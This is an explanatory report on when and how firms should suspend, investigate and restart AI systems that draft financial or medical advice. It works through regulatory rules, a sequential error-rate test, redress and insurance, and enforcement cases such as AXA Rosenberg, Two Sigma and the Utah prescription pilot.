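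MAS has since issued broader guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite, meaning how much risk the firm will accept. A firm could express part of its risk appetite as the error rate at which it would suspend a system. The requirements on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management*.

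The EU AI Act contains a duty to suspend, but only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*). The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system may present such a risk, even when used as instructed, to suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. A wrong drug recommendation would qualify if the system were high-risk, but a letter that costs an investor £600 normally would not. Banks and insurers can meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules, but that concession refers only to monitoring, so they probably still have to suspend.

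| Rule | What triggers suspension | Harm required | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC's guide | An error in the algorithm | Likely client loss or breach of the law | Expected |
| Bahrain's rule | An error in the algorithm | Likely client loss, or breach of the law or client agreement | Required |
| Bahrain's rule | Conflicting answers to risk questions | None stated | Required |
| Singapore's digital-advice proposal | An error or bias in the algorithm | None stated | Proposed expectation |
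| EU AI Act, article 26(5) | Reason to think that a high-risk system may present a risk | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Required from December 2027 at the earliest |

None of these rules includes an error rate or a number of clients, so a firm has to work out for itself what "likely" means and how quickly to act.

### What "fixed" means for a language model

With rule-based software, a firm can correct the faulty rule, enter the same client's details again and get the right answer every time. A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same file can produce different letters. Suppose the pension client's file produces a letter without his guarantee in one run out of 20. The firm rewrites the model's instructions and runs the file again. Even if the new instructions made no difference, the firm has a 95% chance of getting a letter that includes the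 guarantee. It would need about 60 such letters in a row to be 95% confident that the omission had become rarer.

The firm could reduce the randomness, but a model that always writes the same letter for this client may still fail for another client whose policy began in 1988, so the tests should include other people with old pensions. They should also include people without guarantees, because a model with strict instructions to look for guarantees may start to invent them.

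It is often easier to take the error-prone step away from the model. A firm whose system quotes an old tax allowance can keep the current figure in a table that a named person updates, and have ordinary software block any letter containing a different one. The firm can then test the block like any other fixed rule and reasonably say it has corrected the defect. This works for figures, dates and standard warnings, but is much less useful for judgements, such as whether a client has understood a risk. For those, "corrected" can only mean that the error rate has fallen below the firm's limit, first in tests and then in use.

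A repair is also reliable only for the model version the firm tested. The supplier may change the model without changing the product's name, and instructions that prevented an error in March may not prevent it in June. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* says MAS's draft guidelines emphasised monitoring because AI performance can change over time. The draft also proposed that firms test third-party AI with their own data and update their contracts, for example to include audit rights. Under the final version, firms are accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), so a supplier's change to the model would be a poor excuse for an error.

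Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, which is worth paying for. A firm that can't get this, or doesn't trust the supplier to announce changes, can run its set of old test cases every morning and hold that day's letters if the results have shifted. This check may still miss a change that affects only unusual clients. If the firm can't establish which version produced a letter, it has little basis for claiming that an old fault is gone.

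### Severity, recurrence and exposure

A firm can judge an error by how much harm it does, whether it will recur, how many clients it reaches, whether the harm can be reversed and how reliably reviewers catch it. Two errors that seem to have similar causes can differ greatly on these criteria.

Suppose an AI system drafts a letter for a solicitor and cites a case that doesn't exist. The reviewer looks up every citation, can't find this one and removes it, so the client never sees it. The next letter will probably cite different cases. The firm should record the error and check some other letters, but it has no good reason to stop using the system as long as its reviewers open every source.

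In the second, a system that advises on investments uses an outdated tax-free allowance for capital gains. The UK allowance was £6,000 in the year to April 2024 and £3,000 in the following year, but the system still uses £6,000. It tells clients to sell investments with a £6,000 gain all at once, so they pay tax on £3,000 of the gain. They could have avoided this tax by selling half now and the rest in the next tax year. The tax is £540 for a basic-rate taxpayer, at 18%, and £720 for a higher-rate taxpayer, at 24%. If two-thirds of the affected clients pay the basic rate, the average loss is £600.

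The old figure is in the system's answers to everyone, but it changes the advice only for clients with gains large enough to matter. If the firm advises 400 clients a day and 5% of them are affected, the exposure is

400 × 5% × £600 = £12,000 a day

The error affects 20 clients a day. After ten working days, 200 clients have lost a total of £120,000, although no single loss would look alarming in a complaints file. If reviewers checked every letter before release and caught 60% of these errors, eight clients a day would still lose a total of £4,800. The firm should suspend the system over the allowance error but not over the invented case, even though the invented case might embarrass the firm more.

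Recurrence therefore matters at least as much as the size of one loss. A reviewer who finds an error can run the same file several times to see how often the error returns, and she can read the letters sent to other clients in the same circumstances. If the first five letters about capital gains all use £6,000, she doesn't need a larger sample to know that the error is systematic.

A firm's insurance may cover less of the loss from one systematic error than from many separate mistakes. ASIC warns that an insurer may treat many clients' losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. With a limit of £1 million per claim, a firm could be covered for all £5 million lost through 50 separate mistakes of £100,000 each, if its total cover allowed it, but for only £1 million of the £5 million lost through one mistake that cost 2,000 clients £2,500 each. ASIC advises firms to consider such clauses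 when they decide how much cover they need.

The decision to suspend should also depend on whether the harm can be reversed. Money can't restore a patient's bone marrow, but if an error loses a client £600 and the firm can afford to repay it, there is some room to investigate before suspending the system.

Reviewers' ability to catch an error can change within an hour. Until someone notices the outdated allowance, reviewers may read past "£6,000" because they remember it from a previous year. Once they have all been warned, they should catch nearly every instance, since the wrong figure is on the page. A warning is much less helpful when the error is an omission. In the £80,000 case, reviewers who know that the transcription tool drops late remarks still have to listen to the recording to check for missing remarks.

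| Error | Harm to a client | Likely to recur? | Can reviewers catch it after a warning? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, removed in review | None | In other forms | Yes, by opening each source | Keep the system and record the error |
| Outdated tax allowance | About £600 | For every client with large enough gains | Yes, the figure is visible | Suspend letters that involve capital gains |
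| Transcript drops late remarks | From nothing to thousands of pounds | Probably | Only with the recording | Suspend advice based on transcripts alone |
| Draft recommends a drug that reacts dangerously with another | Possible death | Whenever the records omit the second drug | Only with complete records | Stop all drug recommendations at once |

### A sequential test for scattered errors

Scattered errors are harder to judge because each has its own explanation. One letter gives the wrong retirement date, another confuses two funds and a third overstates a charge. The firm has to decide whether it has had bad luck or the system has got worse.

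If a manager checks the percentage of faulty letters every evening and suspends the system whenever it seems high, he will eventually be misled by a random cluster of errors. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War, which lets inspectors check the results after every item while keeping the risk of a wrong decision near a level they have chosen.

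The firm chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 1%, and an unacceptable one, such as 3%. It also decides how much risk of a wrong decision to accept, here a 5% chance of suspending a system whose true error rate is 1% and a 10% chance of clearing one whose true rate is 3%. "Acceptable" means only that the firm would not suspend the whole system at that rate. It still has to correct every faulty letter it finds.

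The test then keeps a running score, which shows how much better a 3% error rate explains the results than a 1% rate does. The score starts at 1. An error is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so each error multiplies the score by 3. A sound letter is slightly less likely at 3%, so it multiplies the score by 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98. After each review, the firm compares the score with two lines:

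Stopping line: (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18

Clearing line: 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.105

The firm suspends the system if the test value is 18 or higher. If the value is 0.105 or lower, the firm ends the test, lets the system continue and starts a new test from 1. If the value is between the two, the firm keeps reviewing.

For example, if reviewers find three errors in the first 20 letters, the errors multiply the score by 27 and the 17 sound letters reduce it to about 19 (27 × 0.98¹⁷). That is above 18, so the firm suspends the system. With only two errors, the score would be about 6 and reviews would continue. The firm can print the limits in advance, so a manager can use the test without doing arithmetic.

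| Errors found so far | Suspend if they came within this many reviews | Clear the system at this many reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 111 |
| 1 | – | 166 |
| 2 | – | 220 |
| 3 | 22 | 275 |
| 4 | 77 | 330 |
| 5 | 132 | 385 |

If the true error rate is 1% or 3%, the test takes roughly 200 reviews on average to reach a decision. A firm that reviews 40 of its 400 letters a day would need about a week. At a true rate of 5%, the test would usually stop after a little over 90 reviews.

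When reviewers miss errors, the test takes longer to detect a problem. If they notice only 60% of errors, a true error rate of 5% looks like 3%, and the firm takes about five working days to suspend the system instead of two or three. At £12,000 a day, the loss rises from about £28,000 to about £60,000. The firm can compensate by replacing the test's 1% and 3% error rates with the rates its reviewers would see, 0.6% and 1.8%. Three errors within the first 36 reviews would then be enough to suspend the system. This only works if the firm has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch and reviews a random sample of the advice the test covers.

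A firm that runs the test continuously should expect some false alarms. With a 5% risk in each test and about 220 reviews per test, a sound system will trigger one roughly every 4,400 reviews, or about twice a year at 40 reviews a day. A single test that runs indefinitely can react too slowly to a failure. After 1,000 sound letters, the score would be so low that it would take more than 20 further errors to reach the stopping line, even if the system had just failed completely. Restarting the score at 1 after each clearance mostly avoids this. So does a related method, the cumulative sum chart, which here would never let the score fall below 1. The firm would need to calculate the chart's stopping line separately because the chart has no clearing line. With either method, the firm should restart the score after any change to the model.

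### One severe error

The sequential test counts a wrong retirement date and a fatal drug combination as one error each. Even if the first two letters were wrong, the score would be only 9, so the test cannot stop a system before the third error. Waiting for a third error is sensible for small mistakes, but a firm should act on the first error that puts a patient at risk.

A single severe error can justify a pause even if it is probably a one-off. Suppose a reviewer finds that a draft omitted a guarantee worth £51,400, the value in the pension example. The system drafts four letters a day for clients with guarantees, and the reviewer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it omits the guarantee from every one. Each day the system keeps running then has an expected cost of about £20,600 if nobody catches the omissions (10% × 4 × £51,400). Pausing for a day delays four letters, and those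 clients' decisions can usually wait a few days.

The firm should list the severe errors beforehand, because people under pressure to keep a service running can persuade themselves that almost any error is minor. The list might include advice that could kill or seriously injure someone, or lead a client to lose their home or an irreplaceable benefit, miss a legal deadline or commit an offence. An error on the list should count even if a reviewer caught it, because others have probably got through. If reviewers catch 60% of such errors, they probably miss two for every three they stop.

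A system that writes 100,000 letters a year will occasionally make a severe error by chance, as human advisers do, and a firm that shut it down each time might rarely have it running. The pause should therefore be narrow and short. Within a day or two, someone can rerun the file, read similar letters and look for the cause. If it was a one-off, such as a corrupted document, the firm can resume. If severe errors keep appearing and the firm cannot remove the cause, it should stop using AI for that kind of advice or have a qualified person check every item against the original records.

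### Partial suspension, full review and shutdown

Partial suspension stops only the advice that the fault could affect. The firm with the outdated allowance could block every letter that mentions capital gains and carry on with the others. It could also withdraw one function, such as automatic transcription, and have advisers take their own notes. Or it could return to an earlier version of the system, if it still has one without the fault.

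To suspend only part of a system, the firm has to know which advice the fault affects. For example, a filter for the words "capital gains" would miss a letter that tells a client to "sell the fund this year" but never mentions tax. When the cause is unknown, the firm should start with a wider suspension and narrow it as it learns more. Read literally, ASIC's wording that no advice should go out until the defect is rectified would cover everything the algorithm produces. A firm that keeps part of the service running should be able to show why the defect can't affect that part.

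Returning to full review is suitable when reviewers can catch the error and have time to look for it. For a system that gives automated advice, this amounts to suspending the automated service, since nothing reaches a client until a person has approved it. If each letter takes 20 minutes to review, 400 letters a day would need about 19 reviewers working seven hours each. A firm with only six would also have to cut its volume to about 126 letters a day.

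A complete shutdown is right when no one knows how far a severe fault extends, when the firm has lost the records it needs to find affected clients, or when someone has altered the system without permission. Repairing a live system can do more damage than switching it off. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff tried to fix it while it was running, and one of their changes spread the fault to more servers. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff might have prevented much of that loss by stopping the system before looking for the cause, although bad advice does damage more slowly than faulty trading.

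Some suspensions are not caused by errors. *Design of Algorithm* notes that digital advisers may halt their service in extreme market conditions, when an algorithm's assumptions may no longer hold. The American online investment service Betterment paused trading for part of the morning after Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, and drew criticism for not telling its customers. *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (Hamblin, 2018) reports that MAS expects firms to tell clients in writing when they may override the algorithm or temporarily halt the service.

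### Who can order a suspension

Someone has to be able to stop the system on the day a fault is found. If the outdated allowance is found just after a monthly risk committee has met, waiting 20 working days for the next meeting would cost clients £240,000.

Hamblin explains that MAS holds the board and senior managers ultimately responsible for a digital adviser's algorithms. Bahrain requires them to have a policy on suspending the tool, but they don't have to make every suspension decision themselves. Toyota has long let assembly workers pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem quickly. A firm could similarly let its reviewers flag a problem with one kind of advice, and suspend that kind of advice if nobody solves the problem quickly.

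| Measure | Who could order it | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one letter | The reviewer | The reviewer or a more senior professional |
| Suspend one kind of advice for a day | Any reviewer | The head of compliance |
| Extend a partial suspension, or return to full review | The head of compliance | The head of compliance, with the responsible senior manager's agreement |
| Shut down the system | A duty manager, at any hour | The responsible senior manager, after advice from compliance |

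This arrangement makes stopping easier than restarting, because an unnecessary pause is usually easier to fix than a week of harmful advice. People whose pay depends on sales should not have the power to lift a suspension. Reviewers also need to know that they won't be punished for a false alarm raised in good faith. If a manager reprimands the first person who stops the system, other reviewers will probably wait for somebody else to do it next time.

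The firm also needs a technical way to suspend the system. If only the supplier can switch off the model, a reviewer who finds a serious error outside support hours can't stop it until the support desk reopens. A firm can avoid this by controlling the last step itself, such as the software that releases letters to clients. It should occasionally test that it can stop letters from going out, including one that is already in the queue.

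Regulators can step in when a firm does not. The FCA can impose requirements on an authorised firm, including a ban on certain business, and can make them take effect immediately where it thinks this necessary. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can order an organisation to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules. The organisation has at most 15 working days to comply. If it does too little, the authorities can restrict the system themselves. At £12,000 a day, 15 working days would cost £180,000, so a firm still needs its own switch. Professional boards may also press for a suspension, as Utah's medical board did over the state's prescription-renewal pilot.

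### The harm that suspension does

Most clients of a faulty system were receiving sound advice. In the tax example, a complete shutdown protects 20 clients a day but takes the service away from the other 380. If the delay costs each of those 380 an average of £20, perhaps in late fees or lost interest, the total is £7,600 a day. If the average were above about £32, the shutdown would cost clients more than the error does. A partial suspension is much better. If 40 letters a day involve capital gains, holding only those letters prevents further harm from the error, and the delays cost £800 a day at the same £20 each.

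The comparison can't justify sending advice that the firm knows is wrong, because the firm owes each of the 20 clients a duty of care and can't accept their losses to spare other people inconvenience. But the comparison does show why a firm should try to work out quickly which cases a fault affects, even after it has stopped the whole system to be safe.

Clients who lose an automated service may have no adequate replacement. In its 2016 guide, ASIC supported digital advice partly as a cheaper option for Australian adults who didn't seek personal advice, since only about 20% did. Someone who can't afford a human adviser might postpone a decision, which is often harmless, or ask a general chatbot, with no right to compensation. In medicine, postponing can be dangerous, because a patient whose prescription isn't renewed may run out of an essential drug.

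Replacing a suspended AI system with human drafting can lead to more errors. Staff who suddenly take over hundreds of cases will make mistakes too, and more of them as they get tired. If the AI system's error rate rises from 1% to 3% but the overloaded staff get 5% of letters wrong, switching entirely to human drafting would increase the number of errors. The firm would do better to limit the service to what its staff can handle properly.

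A firm can plan for a suspension before the system fails. ASIC expects backup and business continuity plans for the systems that deliver advice. In Bahrain, *Client Agreements and On boarding* requires the client's written agreement to specify what triggers a suspension, how the process works and whether human judgement may replace the tool. A useful plan also ranks clients by how much a delay would harm them. If two human advisers can deal with 30 of the 400 clients a day, they should start with those who face a tax deadline, need money for a house purchase or have already acted on half of the advice. A client who wants to top up a savings account can wait a week.

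## Reporting, redress and restart after an error

Suspending a system protects future clients but does not help those who have already received a letter containing wrong advice. ASIC warns that suspension alone is unlikely to put things right. It expects firms to find and contact the clients who received inappropriate advice, report the error where the law requires it, and compensate anyone who lost money.

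Suppose someone restores an old tax guide to the AI system's document library by mistake. For ten working days, the system uses a capital gains allowance of £6,000 instead of £3,000, and 200 clients receive advice that could cost them an average of £600 each. A reviewer notices the wrong figure on a Monday morning, and the firm suspends all letters about capital gains.

### Records to save before the repair

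Before anyone deletes the old guide, staff should switch off automatic deletion and save the drafts, the letters as sent, the client data and the reviewers' approvals. Otherwise the firm may never be able to show which letters relied on the guide. Staff should also ask the supplier for its logs the same day, because it may delete them within weeks.

The firm then needs to know which model, instructions, documents and client data produced each letter, because the number of clients at risk depends on where the fault lay.

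| Where the fault lay | Whose advice it may have affected |
|---|---|
| The model, after an update | Everyone advised since the update |
| The firm's instructions to the model | Everyone whose draft used those instructions |
| A source document, such as the tax guide | Clients whose drafts drew on that document |
| One client's data | That client, and others whose data came through the same form or transcription tool |

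The document log shows that the guide returned ten working days ago, so the errors probably began then. The firm should still read some earlier letters, because language models can also pick up outdated figures in training and the guide may have made an existing error more common.

One person should keep a dated record of who noticed what, who they told and what the firm decided, including any decision to wait. "Fourteen letters used £6,000" is a better entry than "the AI hallucinated", which is a guess about the cause.

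### Finding every affected client

The firm should search for letters about situations where the error matters, because not every affected letter will mention the £6,000 figure. It sent 4,000 letters in the ten days, and 400 of them involved capital gains. Staff can work out the right advice for each of the 400 and compare it with the letter the client received. They should not rely on a new draft from the AI system, because it may differ from the letter that was sent.

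The firm believes the other 3,600 letters are unaffected. If staff check a random 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are affected, which could still mean 36 clients. The firm might accept that uncertainty if the error were a £600 loss, but it should check every record if the error were a dangerous drug recommendation.

Omissions make the search much harder. In the £80,000 case, searching the fact-finds could not identify the other clients whose spending plans were missing, so the firm would have to go back to the recordings or ask the clients.

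### Clients who can still avoid the loss

Suppose 60 of the 200 clients haven't sold yet. The firm should contact them first, because reaching them in time would save them about £36,000. The message can be short: "Please don't sell the fund yet. Our letter of 10 February used the wrong tax allowance. An adviser will call you by Friday." A qualified person should work out the corrected advice without using the suspended system.

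The other 140 clients have sold, but some can still avoid most of the tax. If a client buys back the same shares or fund units within 30 days, UK tax rules treat the buyback price as the cost of those sold. He could buy back half of what he sold, which removes nearly all the taxable gain on that half, and sell it again in the next tax year. He would pay dealing costs and risk a fall in the price, so he needs advice before deciding.

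When the firm discovers the error, a client who sold on the first day of the error has about 16 days left to use this option. If the firm spends a month finding out who restored the guide before it contacts anyone, all 140 clients will have lost the option.

### Telling the regulator

An Australian firm must notify ASIC in writing within 30 calendar days of first knowing that there are reasonable grounds to believe a "reportable situation" has arisen. Reportable situations include significant breaches of the law, and a breach that causes clients material loss generally counts as significant. Waiting for a final count of affected clients does not extend the deadline. An investigation into a possible significant breach also becomes reportable if it lasts more than 30 days.

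The FCA expects UK firms to report to it anything of which it would reasonably expect notice, and to do so immediately if the matter could seriously harm customers. The UK has no equivalent 30-day allowance for serious failings.

The initial report can be incomplete. The firm with the outdated allowance could state when the error began, which letters it has suspended, and that it has identified 200 affected clients but may have missed up to 36 more. If this estimate proves too high, the firm can correct it more easily than it could explain why it waited months to report.

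### AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has penalised two investment firms that were slow to act on known faults in their quantitative models, which choose investments by calculating from numerical data. Neither case involved a language model or AI-drafted advice.

AXA Rosenberg used a model to manage money for institutions. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the order that settled the case against the firm, traces an error in the model's code to April 2007. One part of the model estimated risks shared by many companies, such as those in a particular industry, and another part used the estimates to build portfolios. Some estimates were decimals and others were percentages, and the code failed to convert them to a common unit, so a risk of 5% recorded as 0.05 would look a hundred times smaller than one recorded as 5. The error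 effectively disabled a main control on risk, and pre-launch tests missed it.

An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with a new version, and wanted to fix it immediately. The firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet and delay the fix until the new version was ready. The firm's policy required staff to tell senior management about any control failure that lost $25,000, and this error lost clients $216.8 million.

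Clients had been complaining that their portfolios depended too heavily on certain industries, and a team in London was investigating. Colleagues admitted the error to that team in September. The investment committee then approved the repair, although some members didn't know they were approving a repair. The chief executive learned of the error in late November. The firm told the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients on 15 April, more than nine months after the discovery. In the meantime, the firm had blamed market volatility for poor results.

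The firm and its affiliates repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry (SEC, 2011). They settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2012) described these cases as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. It took no action against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with investigators.

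According to the SEC's order of January 2025, employees at the hedge fund manager Two Sigma had recognised weaknesses in some investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not take reasonable steps to address them until August 2023. Access controls were so weak that staff who built models could change, without approval, numbers that controlled live trading, and one of them altered more than a dozen models. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that the developer, Jian Wu, altered the models to collect millions of dollars in pay.

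| | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew, and when | An employee and Rosenberg in June 2009; the chief executive in late November | Employees by March 2019 |
| When the firm acted | September to November 2009 | August 2023 |
| Client losses, since repaid | $216.8 million | About $165 million |
| Penalties | $25 million for the firms, $2.5 million for Rosenberg | $90 million |

Two Sigma's penalty also covered a breach of whistleblower rules, because the firm had required departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaint with a regulator.

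A firm that uses AI to draft advice has similar weak points. If any adviser can edit the system's instructions, one could make it favour products that earn him commission, so a second person should approve each change. At AXA Rosenberg, the man with the most authority over the model also decided who could know that it was broken. A reviewer who finds an error therefore needs a way to report it outside the team that built the system.

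The losses are harder to compare. A quantitative model can buy shares for hundreds of portfolios directly, whereas a letter does financial harm only if the client follows it. Investigators can generally rerun a quantitative model and get the same answer, but they may be unable to recreate a language model's letter, so the firm depends more on having kept the original.

### Insurance when one algorithm harms many clients

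Professional indemnity insurance pays when clients claim against a firm for bad advice. It usually covers claims made during the policy year, and later claims about problems the firm reported that year. The firm should tell its insurer as soon as it finds the allowance error, or a claim made next year may fall outside both the old policy and the new one. Policies also commonly bar the firm from admitting liability or promising compensation without the insurer's consent. The firm should agree the wording of its message to clients with the insurer that day, but it shouldn't let 60 clients sell on the wrong advice while it waits for a reply.

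ASIC warns that the insurer may treat all 200 losses as a single claim. Insurers want to limit what one event can cost them, so many policies contain an aggregation clause that combines claims with a common cause, such as one flawed algorithm. Combining claims can leave a firm short of cover for large losses, but it can help when each loss is small. Suppose the firm must pay the first £5,000 of every claim. If the £600 losses were treated separately, none would reach that amount and the insurer would pay nothing. If they were combined into one claim of £120,000, the insurer would pay £115,000.

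In *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003), a bank tried to recover from its insurer about £125 million it had paid to some 22,000 customers over poor pension advice. No customer's claim exceeded £35,000, and the bank had to bear the first £1 million of each claim, so it argued that the losses were a single claim because inadequate training had caused them all. The House of Lords rejected this because the policy combined only claims that resulted from the same act or a related series of acts, and many advisers had made separate mistakes.

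A firm whose fixed algorithm made the same mistake 200 times would have a stronger argument for treating the mistakes as one insurance claim. The argument is less clear for errors in AI-drafted letters, because the model wrote each letter separately and a reviewer approved it. A firm that uses such letters should ask the insurer how it would treat these errors before buying the policy.

The legal minimum insurance cover may not be enough. According to ASIC's *Financial advice update* (2026), a firm earning more than A$2 million from retail clients needs cover roughly equal to that revenue, up to A$20 million. A digital service with 50,000 clients who each pay A$100 would therefore need about A$5 million in cover. If one flaw cost a tenth of those clients A$2,000 each, they would lose A$10 million, about twice the minimum. ASIC expects firms to consider how fast their client numbers are growing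 and to check their policy for gaps at least once a year.

### Calculating and paying compensation

Compensation should put the client in the position he would have been in with the right advice. For a higher-rate taxpayer in the allowance example, that means £720 for the extra tax, plus interest and any cost of correcting his tax return.

Redress also depends on how the investment's price moved after the sale. With the right advice, the client would have kept half his holding until April. If that half was worth £20,000 and then fell by 5%, he would have saved £720 in tax but lost £1,000, so the wrong letter left him £280 better off. If the price rose by 5%, the letter cost him £1,720. The firm should choose how to calculate redress before it knows which method is cheapest, and use that method for every client. It could refund the tax to all 200 and add any missed growth, which would cost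 more but avoid arguments with clients who happened to gain from a price fall.

AXA Rosenberg hired an outside firm, Cornerstone Research, to calculate its clients' losses. For each month, Cornerstone estimated how much extra risk the error had created, how that had affected returns, and how much money the client had invested. It then assumed that the client would have reinvested the difference, so a $20,000 loss in an account that later grew by 10% would count as $22,000. Cornerstone found losses in 608 of the 1,421 portfolios, and the SEC gave AXA Rosenberg 60 days to pay.

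A firm can't offset one client's loss with another's gain. Two Sigma repaid the clients who had lost, even though other clients had gained more in total. Firms should pay without waiting for complaints, because most people would never discover that they had used the wrong allowance.

Clients who discover an error may sue together. Two Australian lawyers explain in *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?* (Dew, 2025) that users of a digital tool could bring a class action if they relied on its advice and lost money. At the time, few Australian class actions had sought damages over the best interests duty, and none of those had involved digital tools.

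### Generative AI errors in 2025 and 2026

*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than six in ten financial professionals surveyed believe an AI-generated error has reached material for clients. The survey did not count how many errors firms actually sent. In two well-documented cases, one in consulting and one in litigation, firms corrected errors that outsiders had found.

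In July 2025, Deloitte delivered a report on the welfare system to the Australian government. Fortune (2025) reports that it cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A researcher noticed the errors. Deloitte replaced the report on 26 September, 84 days after the date on the original, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). The new version disclosed that a generative AI system had been used, and Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. It refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

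Correcting a reference list doesn't prove that Deloitte's findings are right, though they may be. If an invented source supported a finding, someone has to establish whether the real evidence still supports it. Likewise, a firm correcting an error in personal advice should also reconsider the recommendation.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge on 18 April 2026 for a motion containing AI-generated errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that opposing lawyers found the errors, which occurred even though the firm's lawyers must complete training before they can use AI. The firm filed a corrected motion with the changes marked and checked its other filings in the case, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan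 & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. It found clerical mistakes but no more AI errors.

Marking the changes is a good practice to copy because it shows the reader exactly what was wrong. If the cause was a habit of not opening citations, the search would need to be wider, since lawyers could have done the same in other cases.

Financial regulators already have rules they can use against similar failures. *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui, 2026) describes increasing enforcement by American securities regulators as firms adopt AI. In Australia, a lawyer quoted in *AFSLs to expect 'year of accountability' around AI usage* (Arkinstall, 2026) thinks it is "only a matter of time" before ASIC acts over a licensed firm's use of AI.

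### Evidence for restarting the system

Before restarting the system, the firm should understand the cause well enough to reproduce the error and remove it. It can put the old tax guide back into a test copy of the system and confirm that the £6,000 figure returns, then remove the guide and confirm that the figure disappears. If some letters still use £6,000, the guide was not the only cause.

Staff should then rerun the 200 files that went wrong, several times each, because the model's output varies. The repair must pass this test, but passing is not enough, because whoever made the repair may have fitted it to those files. A colleague who did not work on the repair should write new cases, including gains just above and below £3,000 and £6,000, clients with losses from earlier years, and sales just before and after the end of the tax year.

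AXA Rosenberg's error suggests another test. The part of its model that built portfolios barely responded to some of the risk data it received, but the overall results looked plausible enough to pass. A firm can look for this kind of error by changing one fact and checking whether the advice changes. If the system writes the same letter whether or not a pension has a guarantee, it isn't taking the guarantee into account.

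When capital gains letters resume, reviewers should check all of them at first. To rule out an error rate above 1%, they would need to find no errors in 299 letters, which would take seven or eight working days at 40 letters a day. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, they would need 498 letters, or about two and a half weeks. Before resuming, the firm should also decide which result would make it suspend the letters again.

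Sometimes nobody can find the cause of an error. The firm might still restart low-risk advice if ordinary software can reliably block the error, as it can with an outdated tax figure. It shouldn't restart advice that could kill a patient just because the error has stopped appearing.

### When the supplier controls the model

A firm that buys its AI system from a supplier still has to correct any wrong advice it gave clients. It should ask the supplier which version of the model was running on each date, what changed, and whether other customers have reported the same fault. The supplier may refuse to answer or may not know.

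If the firm saved the inputs, it can still investigate from the outside by running them again many times with the same instructions and documents. If an error that used to appear in one letter in 100 now appears in one in ten, the model has probably changed. The firm can also run the inputs through a competitor's model to see whether the same documents produce the error there. But these tests show only when the error occurs, and the supplier could change the model again at any time.

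If the supplier won't provide a fixed version or warn of changes, the firm can limit the system to work that staff can check completely, such as summarising a document the reviewer has open. The firm could also move to another supplier, but would then have to test the new system from the beginning.

The firm may be able to recover some of its costs from the supplier. The lawyers quoted by Dew note that a licensed firm could bring its own claim, depending on what caused the fault and the terms of the supplier's contract. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of £30,000, the firm would bear at least £90,000 of a £120,000 loss. In the allowance example, the firm would probably recover nothing because its own staff restored the old guide.

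## The Utah prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced that patients could ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants and blood thinners. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company with a free health chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a programme in which AI legally takes part in decisions about prescription renewals.

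The pilot involves treatment decisions as well as advice. A client can ignore a bad investment letter, but a prescription renewal goes to the pharmacy as an order, and the patient usually takes the drug. Otherwise, the pilot raises the same questions as AI-drafted advice. The state has published its contract with the company and much of the debate that followed.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. For this pilot, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. Neither office can waive federal law. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

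### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the signed contract, despite its title. It includes Doctronic's description of how a request works. A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the medicine and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.

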